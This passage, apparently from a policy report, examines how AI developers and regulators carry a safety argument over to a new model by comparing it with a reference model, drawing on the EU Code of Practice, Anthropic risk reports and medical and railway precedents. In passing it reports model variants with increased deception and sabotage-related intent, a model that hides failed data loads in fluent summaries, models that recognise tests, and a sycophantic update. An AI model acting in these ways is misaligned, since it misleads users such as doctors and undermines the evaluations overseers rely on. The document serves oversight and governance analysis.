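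| Other changes | Judges other models' compliance with harmful requests much more leniently; invents slightly more | Sometimes complies with misuse that Anthropic hadn't meant to allow |
| Signs of deception or sabotage | Modest increase | Little or no change |
| Anthropic's conclusion | Some mild causes for concern, but little sign of severe or hidden problems | No specific concern about sabotage |

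Anthropic used only automated behavioural tests for these variants. It expected that evidence about their capabilities, behaviour during training and, to a lesser extent, internal states would resemble what it had already published about the original models. The tests found side effects in both variants, which supports retesting even lightly fine-tuned models. The first variant's narrow use limits the consequences, since Anthropic doesn't generally use it to grade other models or give it the same opportunities for sabotage as its main models.

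Anthropic was reassured that the variant's modest increases in deception and sabotage-related intent stayed within the very low range of the company's recent models. That range works like an equivalence margin based on how much past models varied rather than on how much change would be harmful. If one recent model had been more deceptive, the range would have been wider and the same variant would have looked more ordinary.

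### When a new analysis is due

Anthropic now relies less on numerical thresholds to decide when to repeat its analysis. Its 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It still publishes a system card, a shorter account of a model's abilities and behaviour, with each release.

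Between reports, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis in two situations:

- It publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- It decides that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating research, than every such model. It then has 30 days to publish.

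For public releases, only an increase in capability triggers a separate analysis. A model that is no more capable than the last one but better at recognising tests doesn't need one before the next scheduled report. Haiku 4.5 fell outside the pilot argument because it was better at recognising tests. The system card may describe such a difference, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to work out at release how it affects the wider argument.

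The rule also sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". The pilot report's limits were rough, but an outsider with the right data could have checked some of them. Now the decision depends on Anthropic's judgment of its own model. This flexibility has some value because compute and test scores can be poor measures of risk, but it makes the published reasons for each decision more important.

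Anthropic relied on this kind of judgment when it decided that Claude Opus 4.8 didn't need a new risk report. It concluded that the model didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, whose risks the company had already analysed. Against this conclusion, critics cited higher scores on two tests, a changed threshold and weaker resistance to attack.

Higher scores count directly against Anthropic's reason if the tests measure abilities that its safety argument assumes the model lacks. A changed threshold makes it harder to tell whether the model stayed within the old limit. Weaker resistance to attack is a separate objection, because a model can be less capable than its reference and still easier to manipulate. If the reference's safety case relied on its resistance to attack, comparing capabilities wouldn't show that the case also covers the new model.

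By August 2026, the reference had changed again. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from that month focuses on Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2", with a separate section on other models. It gives four reasons for thinking that these models have no severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed, one of which is experience with earlier Anthropic models. But Anthropic also says that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. If that happened, a good record with smaller models would be a poor guide to larger ones.

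In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But it disagreed about whether those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they already had. METR had read a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data, so the disagreement can't be explained by METR having seen only the public version.

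*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on less information, relying solely on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers could assess the report's reasoning but not independently check the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

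Under the policy, Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers models that have reached its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information a reader would need to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request one. Otherwise, Anthropic can decide, without any outsider checking the comparison, that an old argument covers a new model.

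### Comparing two versions test by test

In November 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. The new model scored about the same on most alignment tests, but in two it was worse at reporting obstacles to its work. A customer learns more from results like these than from a statement that an old report still applies, because they show which behaviour has changed. But the results don't establish whether the old safety argument depended on that behaviour.

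Suppose the hospital asks a model to summarise a patient's records and the latest blood tests fail to load. The old model mentions the missing results, and the new one writes a fluent summary without mentioning them. If doctors rely on the model to tell them what it couldn't find, the hospital shouldn't accept the update because the new model did well on other evaluations. It could keep the old model for this task or have the software itself warn doctors when a file fails to load.

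## How regulators accept comparison with an approved reference

A developer that extends its own safety argument to a new model chooses both the reference and the standard of comparison, but regulators can set these instead. The European Union did so for the most advanced AI models in July 2025, so the rule does not have much of a record yet. Regulators of medical devices, medicines and railways have accepted comparisons with an approved reference for longer, with very uneven results.

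### The European rule for AI models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the code's signatories.

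Signatories normally take each model through a full assessment before release. They identify its systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they aren't. Appendix 2 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter allows lighter treatment for a model that resembles a safe one. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set three conditions for a "safe reference model":

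1. The model was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full assessment with acceptable risks and the AI Office, which enforces these rules, has received the report.
2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the developer's own models, and for any other model if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
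3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A second model may then count as "similarly safe or safer" on three further conditions:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
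3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, so a model could count as similarly safe on cyberattack risk but not on biological weapons risk. A developer that lacks information about the reference, or whose measurements may be wrong, has to allow "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but the Code doesn't define how wide that is.

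A model that qualifies escapes several duties:

| Duty | Model without a reference | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluation before release | Required, unless the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required for that risk |
| A new report to the AI Office every six months | Required for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
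| A public summary of the report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

The developer still has to identify risks, maintain safeguards, monitor the model in use and report serious incidents. In its report to the AI Office, it must also justify its claim that both models meet their conditions.

If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete everything it had skipped. This rule is useful because a fault in a reference is a reason to re-examine every model that relied on it. But six months is a long time if both models share a dangerous fault. The developer would then have to rely on the Code's other provisions, which require it to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable.

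### A distilled student and a more capable successor

If a developer distils its largest model into a smaller one that is still big enough for the Code to apply, the smaller model will probably pass the benchmark condition, since a distilled model usually scores lower than the original. The condition makes sense for tests of dangerous abilities, where a lower score means less risk, but not for tests of refusals, where a lower score is worse.

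The student's refusals therefore come under the third condition, which depends on what the developer knows and can foresee. Distillation has made some students much easier to attack, so a developer can hardly call weaker refusals unforeseeable. But the appendix doesn't explicitly require the developer to test for them, and a developer that hasn't attacked its student has no "known differences" to declare. The safety margin should close this gap if the AI Office insists on it.

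How the developer distributes the student also matters. If the developer keeps the teacher on its own servers but publishes the student's weights, attackers can remove the student's safeguards. This creates a new way to cause harm, so the student could fail the first condition even if it behaves identically to the teacher.

A supplier that bought training data generated by another company's model has seen only that model's answers, so it probably can't show that it knows the model well enough to use it as a reference. Even developers that share information may struggle to compare results. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when they evaluate biological risk.

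A clearly more capable successor fails the benchmark condition for any risk that its new abilities affect, and needs the full assessment. This is the right result when the safety case relied on the older model being unable to do something. The result is less clear for a successor that has the same scores but is better at recognising tests. The Code lists that ability among possible sources of systemic risk, so the developer should consider it under the third condition. The ability also makes the benchmark scores less trustworthy, as with Claude Haiku 4.5.

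For compressed and further-trained copies, the Code will often require an updated report instead of a comparison between two models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes Commission guidelines that treat anything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as the same model. The developer must test for material changes in the model's capabilities or tendencies, even after a small update, and must update its report before releasing any such change.

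### References that skipped the assessment

A model can serve as a reference without having had the full assessment if it was already on the market when the chapter was published on 10 July 2025. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were all available by then. Without an exception like this, developers would at first have had no reference to compare with. But a model's release does not show that its risks are acceptable. The developer must still know the model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable, but no one is required to have looked for such reasons as thoroughly as a full assessment would.

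The exception matters less over time for flagship models because they now far exceed the models of mid-2025, but it could still cover new small models for years.

The Code appears to prevent long chains of comparison. A newer reference must have completed the full assessment, which rules out a similarly safe model that relied on the exemptions. On this reading, such a model can't become the reference for the next one, so small differences can't add up from release to release.

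### The rule in practice

The exemption is deliberately broad. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, describes a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little left to do for them. Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, sees this as a way to concentrate effort on the frontier. That is sensible if the smaller models are merely less capable, but their safeguards may also differ in how well they work.

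CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objects to the limits on publication because they reduce outside scrutiny of developers' safety practices. They also make it hard to tell how developers use the exemption. A developer sends its justification to the AI Office and needn't publish even a summary, so some developers may have used the exemption even though there is no well-known public case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the EU, explains that the company decides whether risks are acceptable by comparing models with capability tiers, not with a reference model.

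The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026) complains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that compliance still depends partly on developers' own criteria, and that nobody requires them to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. The complaint applies to this rule because the developer picks the relevant benchmarks and decides which gains are minor.

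The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An incident could give a developer reasonable grounds to doubt a reference, but it wouldn't automatically remove its status.

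Guidance on borderline cases would help. In July 2026, the signatories' taskforce discussed monitoring after release, but CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) mentions no discussion of reference models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Code will be reviewed at least every two years, and guidance can be issued between reviews.

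### Medical devices and the ancestry of a hip implant

American law has long let companies use older products as references. To sell a moderate-risk medical device, a company usually has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company must provide evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Most of these applications, known as 510(k) submissions, contain no clinical trial. High-risk devices normally need premarket approval, for which the company has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly.

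When Congress created this system in 1976, it let devices already on the market serve as predicates, much as the EU later did with AI models. But American law also lets a device cleared by comparison serve as the predicate for another, so a chain of comparisons can span decades without anyone testing the latest device on patients.

In 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced one such chain in the *New England Journal of Medicine* for the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The chain ran through dozens of devices and more than five decades, back to early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using. FDA had cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after British registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. About 93,000 people worldwide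 had received an ASR hip, and in many of them metal particles from the joint had damaged the surrounding tissue.

Small differences built up along the chain, though each comparison may have looked reasonable. A company could also cite different predicates for different features, so a design might combine features in a way that had no precedent, even if each feature had one. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its sycophantic update of GPT-4o. In 2016, the FDA began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips.

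Recall statistics are harder to interpret. Diana Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) studied 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in FDA's most serious class. FDA had cleared the device through the 510(k) process in 71% of them and given it premarket approval in 19%, but far more devices go through the 510(k) process. Dubin and colleagues (2021) counted recalls of any severity among devices from 2008 to 2017, and found that companies had recalled about 11% of the cleared devices and 27% of the approved ones. Approved devices are usually riskier to begin with, so the higher rate doesn't show that approval makes devices worse.

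A more relevant study, by Kushal Kadakia and colleagues (2023), compared cleared devices with one another. Devices whose predicates had undergone one of the most serious recalls were about six times as likely to have such a recall themselves. This may be partly because some kinds of device are more dangerous than others, but it is also what one would expect if faults passed from predicates to the devices based on them, as errors pass from teacher to student. A recalled device can often still be used as a predicate, and FDA doesn't automatically reopen the clearance of devices that relied on it. The Code's six-month rule is stricter in this respect.

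An Institute of Medicine committee concluded in 2011 that 510(k) clearance doesn't generally establish that a device is safe and effective, and recommended replacing the process. FDA kept it, but since 2019 has let makers of some well-understood products, such as ordinary urinary catheters, meet fixed performance criteria instead of comparing their product with a predicate. In 2023, FDA also proposed that companies avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems.

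Makers of AI devices can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests for each and the results that would count as a pass. If the FDA approves it, the maker can release updates that follow the plan without a new submission. The plan sets the margin before anyone sees the results, but it works only for changes the maker can describe in advance.

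### Why the rule for generic medicines works

A generic medicine contains the same active ingredient as the original, in the same strength and form. The maker doesn't have to repeat the original's trials. It usually has to show only that the two products deliver the ingredient to the blood at about the same rate and in about the same amount.

In a typical study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take one product and, after a break, the other. Researchers take repeated blood samples and calculate each product's highest concentration and the area under its curve of concentration over time, which measures total exposure. For each measure, they estimate the ratio of the generic's average to the original's. The 90% confidence intervals for both ratios must lie entirely between 80% and 125%.

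The limits of 80% and 125% are symmetrical as ratios, though they are not equally far from 100%. If one product gives 80% of the exposure of another, the second gives 1 / 0.8 = 125% of the exposure of the first. Researchers therefore do the calculation on logarithms, where the two limits are equally far from zero. The procedure is the same pair of one-sided tests that researchers use to compare language models.

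The rule doesn't let a generic deliver 20% less than the original, though people often think it does. If a study of 24 volunteers has a standard error of 0.05 on the logarithmic scale, the interval extends 1.717 × 0.05 = 0.086 on either side of the estimate.

| Measured ratio | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% to 104% | Pass |
| 85% | 78% to 93% | Fail |

The second product fails although its measured ratio is within the limits. Most generics come much closer to the original. Barbara Davit and colleagues at FDA (2009) reviewed 2,070 studies of generics that FDA had approved over twelve years and found that total exposure differed from the original's by 3.6% on average. For drugs where a small change in dose can do harm, such as the blood thinner warfarin, FDA uses narrower limits.

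This comparison lets regulators apply the original's safety record to the generic because pharmacologists know what determines the drug's effect. For most drugs of this kind, it depends on the molecule and its concentration in the blood. If both are the same, the generic has the same effect as the original. Inactive ingredients can still cause allergies, and the factory still needs inspection, but nobody has to test the generic separately on every disease the original treats.

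In a well-known failure, FDA approved a generic version of Wellbutrin XL, a slow-release antidepressant, in 2006. The company had tested only the 150 mg tablet, and FDA assumed that the 300 mg tablet would also match the brand-name drug. Patients reported side effects and the return of their depression. The company withdrew the 300 mg tablet after FDA tested it and announced in 2012 that it was not equivalent. The two tablets contained the same molecule and belonged to one product line, yet the result for one didn't hold for the other. A hospital takes a bigger risk if it tests a student model at one size and installs another.

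### Biosimilars and the sensitivity of measurements

Biological medicines, such as antibodies for cancer or arthritis, are large molecules that manufacturers produce in living cells. Two manufacturers can't make exactly the same mixture, because the cells fold the proteins and attach sugars to them in slightly different ways. Even batches from one factory vary. Regulators therefore require a copy, called a biosimilar, to be "highly similar" to the original, with no clinically meaningful differences.

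Regulators first wanted several kinds of evidence. Companies compared the molecules in the laboratory, measured their concentration in people's blood, checked for immune reactions, and often ran a comparative efficacy trial, in which patients with a disease received one product or the other. In October 2025, FDA published draft guidance that would make the efficacy trial unnecessary for most biosimilars. FDA wrote that these trials usually take one to three years, cost about $24 million on average, and are less sensitive than laboratory analysis to differences between products.

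It seems strange that a trial on patients could be weaker evidence than a laboratory test, but the arithmetic of non-inferiority explains it. Suppose 60% of patients respond to the original. With a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of passing, the number of patients per group is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / m²

A trial with a 10-point margin needs about 300 patients per group, and one with a 2-point margin needs about 7,400. Many drugs are also given at doses where a slightly weaker version would work almost as well, so a defect in the molecule might hardly change the response rate. Laboratory instruments can detect a change in a protein's sugars directly.

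FDA's proposal requires that both products come from well-defined cell lines and be pure enough to analyse thoroughly. Scientists must generally understand how the product's measurable properties affect its clinical performance, and have tests for those properties. Comparing concentrations in people's blood must also be feasible and relevant to how the drug works. Companies would still assess immune reactions, and a trial might still be necessary for some products, such as eye injections, which act where they are injected.

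The draft doesn't bind companies or FDA. Britain's medicines regulator had already said in 2021 that most biosimilars wouldn't need an efficacy trial. Clinical experience supports the change. Thomas Herndon and colleagues at FDA (2023) combined studies of 5,252 patients who had switched between originals and biosimilars, and found no difference in deaths, serious side effects or the number who stopped treatment.

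Regulators remain cautious mainly because of possible immune reactions. In 1998, Johnson & Johnson changed a stabilising ingredient in its anaemia drug Eprex. Over the following years, some patients developed antibodies that stopped their bodies from making red blood cells. The harm was too rare for an ordinary trial to detect, and researchers still disagreed about the exact cause years later. The design of the active molecule hadn't changed, so laboratory similarity alone would have been falsely reassuring.

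### Proven systems on the railways

European railway law treats comparison as one of three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. When a company makes a significant change, such as installing a new signalling system, it first has to list the hazards. For each hazard, it can follow an established technical code, compare the system with a similar reference system, or estimate the risk explicitly. Regulation 402/2013 lets a reference system stand in for an explicit estimate on these conditions:

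- It has already proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval today in the country that is making the change.
- It has similar functions and interfaces.
- Its operating conditions and its environment are similar.

The company can then take its safety requirements from the reference's safety analysis or service record. Any hazard the reference doesn't cover needs separate treatment. If the new system deviates from the reference, the company has to show that the new system is at least as safe, using another reference or one of the other two methods. An independent body assesses whether the company applied the process properly.

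Two details would improve the rules for AI models. First, the reference must still qualify for approval, so an old system doesn't remain a reference just because it was once acceptable. Second, when a company decides whether an update is significant, it must also consider all the recent minor changes it hasn't assessed, so it can't avoid an assessment by splitting one large change into many small ones.

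European railways have few fatal accidents for the distance people travel, but it is hard to say how much this method has contributed to that. The railways also have trained staff, strict operating rules and long experience with the same kinds of equipment, and accident statistics don't separate the systems that companies justified by comparison from the rest.

A failure in another industry shows why the conditions on use matter. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused navigation software unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The new rocket picked up horizontal speed earlier in flight than Ariane 4 ever had, and one value became too large for the space the software allowed for it. The navigation system shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

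### What language models lack

Comparison has worked best where people understood what produces the effect, could measure small differences in it, and kept the use the same. The hospital's student model falls short on all three conditions, but more on some than on others.

| | Generic tablet | ASR XL hip | Hospital's student |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines whether it is safe? | Mainly the molecule and its concentration in the blood | Partly known: designers knew that metal wears, but not how badly this design would | Mostly unknown |
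| Do the measurements detect differences that matter? | Yes, with a few dozen volunteers | Tests before release didn't reveal the failure rate | For common errors, but not for rare or unfamiliar ones |
| Does the use stay the same? | Same conditions and doses | Same intended use, but a new combination of parts | Only if the hospital keeps it the same |

The biggest gap is in knowing which properties have to match. A chemist can say which ones matter for a tablet, so a match on those justifies a claim about patients nobody has tested. A developer can count the student's weights, measure its activations and compare its probabilities with the teacher's, but nobody can yet say which of these would have to match for the student to refer the same patients as the teacher.

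FDA proposed to rely on laboratory analysis of biosimilars partly because scientists know how the measured properties affect patients. Tests of token probabilities can detect even tiny updates to a language model, but the main difficulty is that nobody can yet say how a given shift in those probabilities will affect the model's refusals. Developers therefore can't replace tests of behaviour with more precise measurements of the model itself.

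The hospital has the most control over use. It can restrict the student to appointment letters, keep the clerk's check and refuse new tools, just as a railway company keeps a proven signal in familiar conditions. It can't do this for a general assistant that answers any question a doctor types. Use of the EU's reference models can't be restricted this way either, since their users are the general public, so the Code has to ask developers what new uses they foresee.

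Some changes to a language model are close to the case of a generic tablet. If the hospital moves the large model's weights unchanged to a different server, engineers know what should stay the same and can test this by comparing the token probabilities from both machines. They would still need to check the system prompt, the settings and the way requests reach the model.
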